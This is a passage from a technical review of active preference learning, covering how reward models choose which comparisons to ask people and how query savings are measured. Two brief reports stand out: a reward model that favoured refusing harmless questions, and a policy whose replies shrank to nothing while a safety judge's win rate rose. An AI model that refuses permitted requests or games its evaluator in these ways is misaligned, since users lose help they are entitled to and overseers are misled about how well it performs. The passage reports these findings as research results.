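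Adding features also reduces the advantage of chosen questions if the boundary between the two choices can have almost any shape. With ten features, a steady slope and the roughest boundaries that Castro and Nowak consider, halving the excess risk takes about 45 times as many questions if they are chosen and 64 times as many if they are random. Large savings with many features therefore require a strong assumption about how those features determine the person's choice.

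### Ranking many items

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, make such an assumption. They give each item a position in a space of d dimensions. For flats, the dimensions could be rent and size. The person has an ideal point in the same space and always prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. The system is given the items' positions but not the ideal point, and has to rank all n items.

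Sorting 100 items with no assumptions takes at least 525 comparisons because so many rankings are possible. If the items are points on a plane, ranked by their distance from a person's ideal point, only about 12 million rankings are possible, and 24 ideally chosen questions could identify the right one. Each comparison shows which side of the line midway between two items the ideal point is on. The answers confine the ideal point to a small region, and most of the remaining lines miss that region, so the system can infer those answers without asking.

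Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm adds items to a ranking one at a time in random order. For each new item, it goes through the comparisons with earlier items and skips any whose answer it can deduce from previous answers, so it needs no formula for the value of a question. Once k items are ranked, the chance that previous answers don't settle a given comparison with the next item is on the order of 1/k². There are k such comparisons, so the new item needs about 1/k questions on average, ignoring a constant. Summed over all n items, this grows with log n, and the full bound is proportional to d log n, where d is the number of dimensions. In simulations with 100 items and between 1 and 100 dimensions, the algorithm never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions.

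Random comparisons do far worse. A hundred items form 4,950 pairs, and the system has to ask about all of the few whose lines border the ideal point's region. In two dimensions, random selection needs about 3,500 questions before it can have an even chance of determining the ranking. A list fixed in advance also has to include almost every pair, so the saving here comes from choosing each question based on earlier answers.

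Part of this gap comes from requiring an exact ranking. Another of Jamieson and Nowak's results is that, in d dimensions, a system that correctly ranks m randomly chosen items can place the rest so that the share of misordered pairs is on the order of d/m². A designer could pick 20 of the 100 items at random and ask about all 190 pairs among them, without adapting the questions to the answers. In two dimensions, the error would be on the order of 2/400, or half a percent, times an unknown constant. That would be accurate enough for many purposes.

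The d log n figure is also an average over all possible rankings. Even in two dimensions, some arrangements of the items give the region so many borders that the system needs at least n − 1 questions.

When answers can be wrong, the system can ask the same question several times and take the majority, provided each repeat gets a fresh answer. A single person may repeat the same mistake, so Jamieson and Nowak also give a version that uses comparisons with other items. To check whether A beats B, it draws items at random from those that could lie between them and compares each with both. When mistakes repeat in this way, no method can guarantee the exact ranking.

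They tried this version on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. With the sounds placed in two dimensions, it used 14.5% of the possible comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with the human judgements on 31% of pairs. The two-dimensional map, which they built from all the judgements, disagreed on 23%. The algorithm thus came fairly close to the best the map allowed, but the map described people's judgements rather poorly. They did not test the same number of random comparisons.

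### Preferences that no strategy finds cheaply

Some preferences take many answers to learn, however well the system chooses its questions. Dasgupta showed in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* (2005) that, within a single family of possible preferences, some can take on the order of log(1/ε) answers to learn and others on the order of 1/ε, where ε is the share of cases the system may get wrong.

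Suppose someone prefers having a fan on to having it off, except within a narrow band of speeds where it rattles. The band is one of 1,000 equal segments of the dial, and nothing indicates which one. A question about any other segment gets the answer "fan on" and rules out only that segment. Finding the band takes about 500 questions on average, and asking about the segments in random order works as well as any other strategy. Every possible first question has an expected information gain of 0.011 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question that halves the possibilities.

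If the fan rattled over a quarter of the dial, it would take about four random questions to find a setting that rattles. Halving would then take at most ten more questions per edge to locate both ends of the rattling range to within 1/1,024 of the dial, for a total of about 24.

Whether the search is worthwhile depends on the consequences of missing a rattle. A system that assumes the fan never rattles is already correct for 99.9% of the dial, but it would need nearly 1,000 questions to rule out an exception. A developer can ignore the rattle if it is only annoying, but average accuracy is the wrong measure if running the fan at that speed would break it.

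### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have proved similar results for reward models that score chatbot responses. They nearly always assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model.

#### A prompt that random selection misses

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) constructed a pool of N prompts in which random selection leaves a large error. Each prompt has two responses, and the reward depends on two features. For all but one prompt, the better response scores 1 higher on the first feature and the same on the second. For the remaining prompt, the better response scores 0.5 lower on the first feature and 0.87 higher on the second.

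With 10,000 prompts, the construction sets the true weights to about 9.2 and 16, so the better response has 9.2 more units of reward on every prompt and the person almost never chooses wrongly. A system that draws 100 prompts at random has at least a 98% chance of missing the odd prompt and getting only correct answers. These answers show that the first feature is good but give no information about the second. Because the total size of the weights is limited, the fitted reward model puts all the weight on the first feature. On the odd prompt, the model therefore scores the worse response higher, which loses 9.2 units of reward. More random questions are unlikely to help as long as the budget is much smaller than the number of prompts.

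This loss is the maximum over all 10,000 prompts. The average is less than 0.001, so the theorem matters mainly to developers who worry about rare failures. Avoiding the loss doesn't require adapting the questions to the answers. The features alone show that the odd prompt is unlike the others, so a D-optimal list drawn up in advance would include it.

Das and colleagues propose a rule that picks the prompt and the pair of responses whose reward difference is most uncertain. They prove that, under this rule, the worst loss on any prompt falls at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of answers. The bound includes a factor that grows with the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) the model allows. In their hard case, where answers are nearly certain, that value is about 100 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful for 100 questions. The rule still succeeds there because the odd prompt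 is the most uncertain after one ordinary prompt, and two correct answers are enough to recover both weights.

Das and colleagues also tested a simplified rule on real text. The rule measures uncertainty from the features alone, so the answers didn't affect which pairs it chose. The first test used film reviews and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a sentiment classifier as the simulated annotator. A reward model trained on 5% of the pairs, selected by the rule, was more accurate than one trained on 40% selected at random. Because the rule ignored the answers, this large saving is evidence for good design rather than for adapting questions to earlier answers.

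The second test used Anthropic's public collection of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. When each policy had been trained on 2,000 answers, the one that used the rule beat the one that used random selection in 60% of comparisons. The researchers had built the pool so that more than half of its 8,000 pairs were close in reward, and they expected random selection to do badly on it.

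#### Why near-ties matter

Zhao and Jun, in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, set the stricter goal of correctly predicting the preferred response for every pair in the pool. For this goal, a large uncertainty doesn't always matter. Suppose the confidence interval for one pair's reward difference runs from 1 to 5, and another's runs from −0.1 to 0.3. The first interval is ten times as wide, but it lies entirely above zero, so the better response is already clear. The second includes zero, so that pair is still undecided. D-optimal design and the rule of Das and colleagues depend mainly on the width of these intervals and don't account for whether they include zero.

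Zhao and Jun's simpler rule picks the pair with the largest value of

half the width of the range − size of the estimated reward difference.

This is how much the range must shrink on each side before it excludes zero. The amount is 0.1 for the undecided pair and −1 for the settled one, so the rule selects the undecided pair for the question.

Their example has d pairs, each of which depends on its own weight. The rewards differ by 1 in every pair except one, a near-tie in which they differ by ε. Settling a pair takes a number of answers proportional to 1 divided by the square of its reward difference, so the near-tie needs by far the most. The rule of Das and colleagues spreads its questions almost evenly, so every pair gets about as many as the near-tie needs, and the total is on the order of d/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops asking about a pair once it is settled, which reduces the total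 to the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, these totals are 10,000 and 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. Random selection from the same 100 pairs would also spread its questions evenly, so by the same estimate it would need 50 times as many questions as Zhao and Jun's rule.

About half of those 200 questions go to a single pair, on which a mistake would reduce the reward by only 0.1 units. A developer whose goal was to give users good responses might prefer to leave that pair undecided. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank the other responses correctly as well as pick the best one. The calculation also relies on about 100 independent answers to one comparison, which is unrealistic for a single person, who would remember the question.

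Their second algorithm has a more general guarantee. The main term in the number of questions it needs depends on how hard the particular pool is, including its near-ties and how much an answer about one pair reveals about the others. Zhao and Jun also prove that no method that works on every such problem can improve on this term by more than a constant factor. That factor is about 1.4 if no reward difference exceeds 2.2, the difference at which people choose the better response 90% of the time, but it is nearly 3,000 if differences reach 10. In that case, the theorem leaves open whether another method could need far fewer questions.

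Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on the same Anthropic collection. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule led to more accurate preference predictions than random selection and four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved slowly, whereas asking about the pairs closest to a predicted tie started slowly and caught up. Reward models trained with the simpler rule also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two published reward models, although some differences were within the margin of error.

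#### From theorems to neural networks

These proofs require fixed features. In their experiments on real conversations, Zhao and Jun met this condition by freezing a language model and training only a final layer of weights on top of it. When developers train the whole network, the features change with every batch of answers. A pair that looked redundant may become informative, and the system's uncertainty about it no longer follows from the formula. Chosen questions may still help such a network, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

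The number of answers needed for the guarantees can also be impractically large. Zhao and Jun tested their second algorithm on 100 artificial pairs with 15 features. For 95% confidence, their formula would require over five million answers in the opening phase alone, but they used 75. The proof also requires the algorithm to repeat all its main questions at the end, because the formula for the final uncertainty is valid only if the choice of questions didn't depend on the answers being analysed. The theorems are therefore more useful for identifying what makes a pool hard than for deciding how many questions to ask.

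Castro and Nowak noted in 2008 that many practical methods did very well with a few answers and then fell behind random selection, apparently because the first answers were misleading. Choosing questions with a reward model can fail in the same way if the model wrongly treats some pairs as settled, because people are then no longer asked about those pairs. Even a selection rule that avoids this problem improves only the reward model, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much of the improvement carries over to the language model trained on it.

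## How query efficiency is measured

Theorists measure query efficiency by the number of questions a system needs to guarantee a result. In experiments, researchers train the system on more and more answers, test it at each stage and plot a learning curve, which shows performance against the number of answers. Each way of selecting queries has its own curve, and how many questions one method saves over another depends on how the researchers compare the curves, how they define performance and which resources they count.

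### Three summaries of a learning curve

Suppose two reward models learn from the same pool of queries, one with random selection and one with active selection. At each stage, the researcher measures how many new comparisons each model predicts correctly. These are invented results:

| Queries answered | Accuracy with random selection | Accuracy with active selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
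| 200 | 62% | 70% |
| 500 | 70% | 73% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 75% |
| 1,200 | 75% | 75.5% |

The simplest measure compares performance after a fixed number of queries. Active selection leads by 8 percentage points after 200 queries but by only 1 after 1,000.

A second summary compares how many queries each method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. To reach 70%, random selection needs 500 queries and active selection needs 200, so the efficiency gain is 2.5. To reach 75%, they need 1,200 and 1,000, a gain of 1.2. A gain quoted without its threshold therefore means little. Neither method reaches 80%, so no gain can be calculated at that level. Real performance curves also fluctuate, so they can cross a threshold more than once, and counting queries up to the first crossing favours whichever method had a lucky early result.

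The third summary is the area under the curve. Dividing it by the number of queries gives the average performance over the budget, which is 71.25% for active selection and 68.25% for random selection if straight lines join the points. This average uses all the results and needs no threshold, but it depends on when the experiment stops. The 3-point difference would have been 4.9 points if the experiment had stopped at 500 queries, and about 0.3 points if it had continued to 12,000 with the two curves identical after 1,200.

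*The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) reviews eight years of conference papers on active learning, the wider field of choosing training data. Of 306 papers that tested a selection rule, 271 plotted performance at each stage and 169 compared it at a final budget. Only 26 compared the number of answers needed to reach a fixed performance, which is what an efficiency gain measures. Readers usually have to judge the curves by eye, and *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this is difficult. If one curve rises quickly and then stalls while another starts slowly and ends higher, the better method depends on the budget.

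Kath and colleagues propose summarizing the whole curve with one number, the speed-up factor. They fit curves of the same basic shape to both methods and calculate what fraction of the random queries the tested method needs. A speed-up factor of 0.4 corresponds to an efficiency gain of 2.5. Using one number assumes that the fraction stays roughly constant as performance improves. That was mostly true on their four classification datasets, but it isn't true of the invented curves above, where the fraction rises from 0.4 to 0.83.

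The size of the pool also limits what an experiment can show. Once both methods have asked every question in a fixed pool, they have the same training data and should perform equally well, so the gain returns to about 1. If an experiment nearly exhausts its pool and the researcher reports only the final result, a useful selection rule can seem to offer no advantage.

### Projecting a gain beyond the data

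A pool doesn't run out if the policy keeps producing new responses. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, worked with such a pool at Google DeepMind. They measured the win rate against the language model as it stood before preference training, and fitted this curve to it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of queries answered. When n equals a, the win rate is 50%, so the trained model is no better than the reference. The exponent b determines how quickly the win rate approaches 100%. With b = 0.1, ten times as many answers reduce the remaining distance by about a fifth.

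Write a₁ and b₁ for the baseline and a₂ and b₂ for the tested method. To find the gain after n queries, let m be the number of queries the baseline needs to reach the same win rate. The two curves are then equal when

(m/a₁)^(−b₁) = (n/a₂)^(−b₂).

Solving for m gives a₁(n/a₂)^(b₂/b₁), and dividing by n gives

efficiency gain = (a₁/n)(n/a₂)^(b₂/b₁).

The gain is therefore proportional to n raised to the power b₂/b₁ − 1. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the gain is a₁/a₂ at every budget, which is the assumption behind the speed-up factor. Otherwise the gain changes with n, growing without limit if b₂ is larger than b₁ and eventually falling below 1 if it is smaller.

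Suppose a₁ and a₂ are both 100, b₁ is 0.1 and b₂ is 0.15. The gain is then the square root of n/100, which is 10 after 10,000 queries and 100 after a million. With a gain of 100, the baseline would need 100 million queries, far more than anyone is likely to ask. Asghari and colleagues used fits of this kind to project a 1,000-fold gain after a million queries.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change such projections. Suppose the gain of 10 at 10,000 queries is reliable, but b₁ is really 0.09 and b₂ is 0.16. The projected gain at a million queries then rises from 100 to about 360. If b₁ is 0.11 and b₂ is 0.14, it falls to about 35. Over the last tenfold range of the data, each of these changes would move the fitted win rate by less than one percentage point. A win rate based on 1,000 yes-or-no judgements has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the measurements could easily fit all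 three projections.

### Measures of performance

In a simulation, researchers choose the true reward, so they can check how well the system recovers it. They still have to decide which errors matter. Suppose the true weights for rent and commuting time are 2 and 1, and the system estimates 4 and 2. It ranks every flat correctly, but it predicts more consistent choices than the person makes.

Real people have no true weights to check against, so researchers measure accuracy on comparisons held out of the training data. The result depends on which comparisons they hold out. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on responses from the language model they planned to improve (on-policy responses) and another on responses from a public dataset. The first correctly predicted 66.0% of comparisons between on-policy responses, and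 the second 58.7%. On comparisons from the public dataset, the second was more accurate, at 76.2% compared with 63.0% for the first.

A more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better policy. Razin and colleagues made a reward model by compressing the scores of their experiment's ground-truth reward without changing their order. This model was 100% accurate, but the policy improved more slowly with it than with less accurate models. Reinforcement learning makes a response more likely when it scores higher than the policy's other responses, so nearly equal scores change the policy slowly. Accuracy matters more in longer training, because the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

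*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested a wider range of reward models and found that those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on its accuracy benchmark produced policies of similar quality. A selection rule could therefore raise a reward model's score by several points without benefiting users. Policies did noticeably worse when the reward model came from a different family of language models than the policy or was trained on different kinds of prompts.

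For a simulated robot, researchers can measure the policy's return, the total true reward it collects. For a language model, they usually measure the win rate, which depends on the judge. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the reward model used in training favoured refusals even for harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A reward model not used in training penalised the same refusals.

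A policy can also raise its win rate while losing general ability. In one run in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, responses shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing within 500 training steps, yet the win rate rose above 70%. The judge was a safety reward model, which may have scored empty replies highly because they contain nothing harmful. The researchers therefore also tested general ability on seven standard benchmarks. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, random selection produced a higher win rate for all three language models tested, but active selection preserved more of their general ability.

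### Keeping the test independent

Researchers should not test a model only on comparisons that the selection rule chose, because those are usually unlike the rest of the pool. Suppose a reward model correctly predicts 95% of clear-cut comparisons and 60% of near-ties, and near-ties make up a fifth of the pool. Its accuracy on the whole pool is 88%. If a rule picks near-ties four times out of five and the researcher holds back some of its choices as a test set, the same model scores 67%. Testing on the comparisons left over after selection overstates the model's accuracy, since the rule has removed many of the difficult ones.

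Researchers should test every method on the same comparisons, drawn at random before selection begins. *Diversity-Based Active Learning* (2026) notes that random sampling gives an unbiased picture of the data. But if people will use the system on prompts that differ from those in the training pool, researchers should draw the test comparisons from those prompts instead.

Related examples should also not be divided between the training and test data. Kath and colleagues kept all of a speaker's recordings in the same set, and researchers comparing written responses can do the same with all the responses to a prompt. Choosing settings or deciding when to stop training requires a third set of data. Asghari and colleagues reserved 1,000 prompts for these decisions and another 1,000 for measuring the final win rate.

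### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers who repeat tests of active learning often get different results. Most of these tests involve classification, but the same problems can affect preference queries. Gonsior and colleagues report that random selection beat most active rules in 89% of experiments in an early study by Evans and colleagues (2013). They also report that Lu and colleagues (2023) repeated a large survey from 2021, got substantially different results and found that more than half of the rules had no significant advantage over random selection.

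To investigate these contradictions, Gonsior and colleagues set up 4.6 million combinations of datasets, selection rules, batch sizes and other settings. They ran each dataset 100 times, with different test sets and starting examples. The choice of software used to implement the same selection rule had a surprisingly large effect, so researchers may need to report the code as well as the formula.

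#### Pool and baselines

A fair comparison requires specifying the pool of questions, since random selection looks worse when the pool contains more useless ones. Random selection should be one baseline, though Kath and colleagues found it in only 241 of the 306 papers. To show that adapting to answers helps, the comparison should also include a well-designed fixed list, such as the evenly spaced prices from the search for a rent threshold or, for options with several features, a D-optimal list. If active selection beats random selection but only matches the fixed list, the gain comes from covering the pool well.

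#### Equal tuning

Researchers should also put equal effort into tuning every method they compare, but they sometimes tune their own more carefully than the baseline. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) recommends training the random baseline with modern regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Any extra answers needed for tuning should count towards the budget.

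*The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025) compares choosing data with two ways to use the available data better. Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples, and semi-supervised learning also trains on examples without answers. The study measures how much each method increases the area under the curve compared with random selection and ordinary training. This helps a developer decide whether to work on the selection rule or the training method.

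#### Repeated runs

One run of each method isn't enough, because neural networks start from random weights and are trained on data in random order. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), the reported performance of random selection has varied by up to 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. The review describes repeated random baselines as the minimum standard.

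The selection rule can also change the rest of the experiment by accident. Programs often draw all their random numbers from a single sequence, generated from a number called a seed. If the rule draws one extra number, every later draw changes, possibly including those that set the model's initial weights. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* (2023) and *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* (2024) avoid this by using separate seeds for the selection rule, the data and the model. Two methods can then start from the same weights and data, which makes the difference between them easier to measure.

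Repeating runs with language models takes a lot of compute. *Random Is Hard to Beat* used three seeds for each setting. In one setting, random selection had an average win rate of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points, as would happen if two runs reached 96% and the third only 29%. The active rule averaged 96.5%, but three runs are too few to estimate how often random selection fails. A standard 95% confidence interval for the random average would extend below 0% and above 100%.

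Researchers should also test several budgets. *nnActive* (2025), which presents a framework for testing active learning on medical images, warns that testing too few budgets can hide a cold start, an early stage when a selection rule does worse than random selection. A developer with a small budget might never get past this stage.

### Simulated annotators

Simulated annotators, which are programs that answer in place of people, make repeated runs affordable. Researchers can ask them thousands of questions, control the amount of noise and compare many selection rules on identical data. However, an efficiency gain measured with a simulated annotator may not carry over to people.

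A simulated annotator that never makes mistakes can exaggerate the saving, because methods such as halving save far more with perfect answers than with noisy ones. A simulated annotator may also fit the reward model's assumptions more closely than people do. Asghari and colleagues used a large reward model trained on human feedback as their simulated annotator and drew each answer from the Bradley–Terry formula, which their own reward model was also based on. They argue that the simulator is much larger than the language models they trained, so its preferences are complex enough for the results to carry over to people. Their argument doesn't address the possibility that human errors follow a different pattern from the formula's.

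In the same experiments, the simulator that answered the training queries also scored the final win rate. If the simulator had a bias, such as favoring longer responses, a more efficient method could learn that bias faster and appear to improve. A separate judge without the same bias could reveal the problem.

Language models can also act as annotators, but their agreement with people varies. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) compared language-model judges with experts on user-interface research. The experts agreed with one another at an average Cohen's kappa of 0.724, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5.4 reached only 0.40 against the experts' majority view, and a one-sentence instruction to judge more conservatively raised this to 0.48. The newer GPT-5.5 reached 0.591.

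A program that agrees well with the majority may still not be a realistic stand-in for an individual. According to *PERSONAJUDGE*, most language-model judges are designed to reproduce the pooled preferences of many annotators. Tests with such a judge can't show whether a selection rule would work for someone with unusual preferences, or whether it would choose the right person to ask. Claims that a method saves people effort therefore need to be tested with people, though the test can be smaller if simulations have already ruled out the weaker methods.

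### Counting costs other than queries

Saving queries doesn't always save time. Suppose active selection reaches 70% accuracy with 200 queries instead of 500, but chooses difficult comparisons that take three minutes each instead of one. People then spend 600 minutes answering instead of 500, despite the 2.5-fold gain in query efficiency.

Selecting the questions also takes computation, which only 57 of the 306 papers in the review by Kath and colleagues measured. With an efficiency gain of 1.2, each chosen query replaces 1.2 random ones, so if all other costs are equal, selection saves money only when it costs less than a fifth as much as an answer. That limit is about 0.14 cents per query for the robot clips in the 2017 experiments, where 5,000 answers cost $36, and 80 cents for a lawyer's comparison worth $4. One selection rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* made each cycle of querying and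 training take 20 times as long, which might be acceptable for the lawyers but not for the robot clips.

Annotators may also have to wait while the system chooses the next batch. Gonsior and colleagues excluded any combination that took more than five minutes per round, reasoning that annotators would wait about as long as a coffee break. If the developer pays annotators during the wait, slow selection raises labor costs as well as computing costs.

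Generating the candidates can take even more computation. Asghari and colleagues' method needed fewer answers than their baseline, but it generated 16 responses to every prompt and asked about only two of them, while the baseline generated two.

Other researchers use "data-efficient" to mean a saving in computation. *OPTune* (2024) separates the computation needed to generate responses from that needed to train on them. It reduces generation by producing new responses only for the prompts whose current responses have the lowest predicted rewards. It makes training more efficient by giving greater weight to pairs with larger differences in reward.

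Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a related method, DOTA, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*. They point out that some earlier methods generated responses to every prompt, scored them with a reward model and trained only on the pairs with the largest score differences. This shortened training but did not reduce the amount of generation. It could also select pairs that the language model already ranked correctly and could learn little from.

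DOTA instead identifies promising prompts first and generates responses only for those. It scores a pair by how much training on it would change the current language model, which it estimates from the probabilities the model gives to the two responses. Across 13 tasks and three language models, Zhang and colleagues reduced total computation about threefold without making the trained models worse. In their process, a reward model chooses the better response, so this result does not measure savings in human answers. A developer who pays experts for every comparison would have to measure those separately.

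## When a question is asked

The same question can be valuable early in training and nearly worthless later. In the example of the flat near the station and the cheap one farther away, the first answer provides 0.53 bits of information and a repeat provides 0.21. After two answers that agree, a third answer provides only 0.03 bits.

A question can also become more valuable later in training. Before a robot can stand, clips of its behaviour show different ways of falling over, and comparing them reveals little about how it should land a backflip. Once the robot starts leaving the ground, a comparison of two landings can correct what it does next. Timing also affects how well a selection rule works, because the uncertainty estimate it relies on is usually least accurate at the start.

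### The first questions

Before anyone has answered a question, the members of an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement contains no information about the person. The first answers can mislead all of them in the same way. If the longer response is better in 60% of pairs, the first three answers will all favour it 22% of the time. Every member may then learn that longer is better. A rule that chooses questions by disagreement can't detect this mistake, because all the members share it. Continuing to ask some random questions gives the system a chance to discover it.

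*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a set of tests for learning from preferences, describes a further problem with robots at this stage. An untrained robot moves incoherently and its clips show little variety, so an annotator can't convey much by choosing between them. PEBBLE, one of the methods tested, therefore lets the robot practise before asking any questions, rewarding it for reaching positions unlike those it has already been in. The first comparisons then show more varied behaviour.

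Language models start from a better position because they can already write sensible responses. Asghari and colleagues examined which pairs their ensemble would choose before it received any answers. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the ensemble's members disagreed most about the pair "positive" and "Neutral", and least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The members' own weights were still random, but they all used the output of a pretrained language model, which probably represents similar statements in similar ways. At this stage, the rule seems to pick pairs that differ in meaning rather than pairs left undecided by the person's earlier answers. The researchers chose these examples as extreme cases, so the rule may often separate pairs less clearly.

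### Schedules and stored behaviour

A developer with a fixed budget also has to decide how many questions to ask at each stage. Lee and colleagues compared three schedules with the same total number of questions. One asked the same number in every session, another started with twice as many and then asked fewer, and the third started with half as many and then asked more. A simulated annotator always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Over ten runs per schedule, neither changing schedule brought a big gain over the constant one in most tasks. But all three kept asking questions during training, so the experiment didn't test asking everything at the start, which Christiano and colleagues tested separately.

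Lee and colleagues also compared rules for selecting pairs of clips from a simulated four-legged robot's past behaviour. Rules based on ensemble disagreement or on the entropy of a single model's predictions did better than random selection. A rule that made the selected clips as varied as possible did no better than random selection and took longer to run. In one test, the annotator could call two clips equally good. Annotators gave this answer more often for pairs chosen by the uncertainty-based rules than for pairs chosen by the other rules, yet the uncertainty-based rules still led to better robots. An answer of "equal" can be useful if the reward model had predicted a clear winner.

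Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that in other experiments such rules had often beaten random selection only slightly. They attribute this to the store of clips, some of which date from when the robot behaved quite differently. If the reward model is still very uncertain about those clips, a rule based on disagreement will choose questions about behaviour that the robot has stopped producing. The answers improve the reward model overall but do little to improve the policy. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

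One demonstration used a simple task in which an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. The system could ask for only eight comparisons, each between two segments of five steps. Both random selection and ensemble disagreement mostly chose segments from places the current policy was unlikely to visit. The agent learned faster when the segments came from its most recent movements.

For simulated robots, their method picks pairs at random from the latest attempts, usually the last ten. They compared it with PEBBLE, which uses ensemble disagreement to choose pairs from a larger store. The table shows the average return (total true reward) after training.

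| Task | Queries | PEBBLE with disagreement | Full method with random recent pairs | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |

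On the walking task, the new method did better with 60 queries than PEBBLE did with 150, which implies an efficiency gain of more than a factor of 2.5 at that level of performance. On the running task, it did about as well with 600 queries as PEBBLE did with 1,000, a gain of roughly a factor of 1.7. These figures are rough because each average comes from five runs and most of the standard deviations exceed 100 points. The new method's averages were also higher on three tasks with a robot arm, but by much less than the variation between runs.

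The full method also gave recent behaviour more weight when training the policy, and it cut each pair of clips into 20 shorter pairs to get more training data from every answer. In a separate test on three tasks, Hu and colleagues changed PEBBLE only by drawing its questions from recent behaviour. Performance still improved considerably, so asking about recent behaviour helps by itself.

In these experiments, random selection from one pool did better than active selection from another. This is compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, who compared the two methods on a single pool. A developer could use both findings by looking for disagreement only among recent clips.

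#### Where the reward model has to be accurate

Hu and colleagues support their explanation with a bound on how wrong the system can be about the future reward of its current policy:

error in estimated future reward ≤ ε/(1 − γ) + α.

Here ε is the reward model's average error on the behaviour that the policy produces, and α is the error that the reinforcement learning algorithm adds when it estimates future reward. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ, which is below 1. At γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step adds at most 1 to the total. The bound doesn't include the reward model's errors on behaviour that the policy never produces.

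However, the bound only covers how well the system can evaluate its current policy. To find a better policy, it may need to know the reward of something the robot has never done. When Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store instead of from recent behaviour, the robots performed worse. But the store contained only what the robot had already tried, so this did not test questions about promising new behaviour.

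Asking mostly about recent behaviour also makes the system more dependent on further answers. On some tasks, the policy stopped improving after the questions ended, as one would expect if it had moved on to behaviour for which the reward model had little training data.

### Asking throughout language model training

Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* tests both the timing of questions and the choice of responses. Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma language model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. They asked one question about each of 200,000 training prompts, on subjects such as writing, coding and mathematics. A simulated annotator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the answers, which arrived in batches of 64.

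The researchers compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Policy changes | Choice of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all the answers | Two random responses |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | After every 25,600 answers | Two random responses |
| Online | Current model | After every 64 answers | Two at random from 16 |
| Information-directed | Current model | After every 64 answers | The two from 16 whose comparison is most uncertain |

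Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 answers to match what the offline method achieved with 200,000. This more than tenfold gain reflects the combined effect of asking throughout training and choosing the pairs. The researchers also say that the periodic and online methods did much better than the offline one, but they don't say by how much.

#### What changed besides the questions

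The offline and online methods differ in both timing and the pairs they use to train the policy. After each batch, the online method trains the policy on the pair from the query and on the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards among the 16 responses. It then generates 16 responses to a second prompt, which needs no answer from the annotator, and trains on two pairs from that set. The offline method trains on one random pair per prompt. The online policy therefore gets four times as many training pairs for each answer, and most of them have a large difference in predicted reward.

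Another difference is what the researchers call an affirmative nudge. They found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then got much worse. In these methods, if the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of winning, training pushes up the probability of that response with a strength of 0.3 (0.8 minus 0.5) and pushes down the other with the same strength. The nudge adds a small positive number to both updates, so a nudge of 0.05 would make the strengths 0.35 upwards and 0.25 downwards. This prevented the collapse in performance. Slowing the learning or returning to an earlier version of the policy could also prevent it, but both gave worse results.

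The periodic method can't show how much of the tenfold gain comes from timing rather than from these changes, even though it trains in much the same way as the offline method. It uses the starting model's responses for its first 25,600 questions, and the researchers measured the main gain at 20,000 answers. By then, its questions have covered the same kind of responses as the offline method's, while the online method has already updated its policy about 312 times. The periodic method can still show the benefit of later updates.

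The online and information-directed methods differ mainly in which two of the 16 responses they show to the annotator. This is the only comparison of the four that comes close to isolating the choice of pair. The information-directed method's reward model also has extra layers, but the researchers report that adding such layers didn't improve the other methods. A smaller complication is that the policy also trains on the pair from each query, so a better pair could help it directly as well as through the reward model.

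A company that now collects all its answers in advance might care only about the total gain, but for one that already updates its model throughout training, the relevant figure is the difference between the last two methods. Asghari and colleagues call both the gain from online learning and the gain from exploration enormous. They say earlier work on active exploration with language models reported gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts.

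#### How the pair is chosen

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. For each pair, the 100 members of the ensemble predict the chance that the annotator will prefer the first response, and the rule picks the pair for which these predictions vary most. Because the rule compares probabilities instead of rewards, it doesn't pick a pair merely because the members disagree about the size of the reward difference when they agree on the winner.

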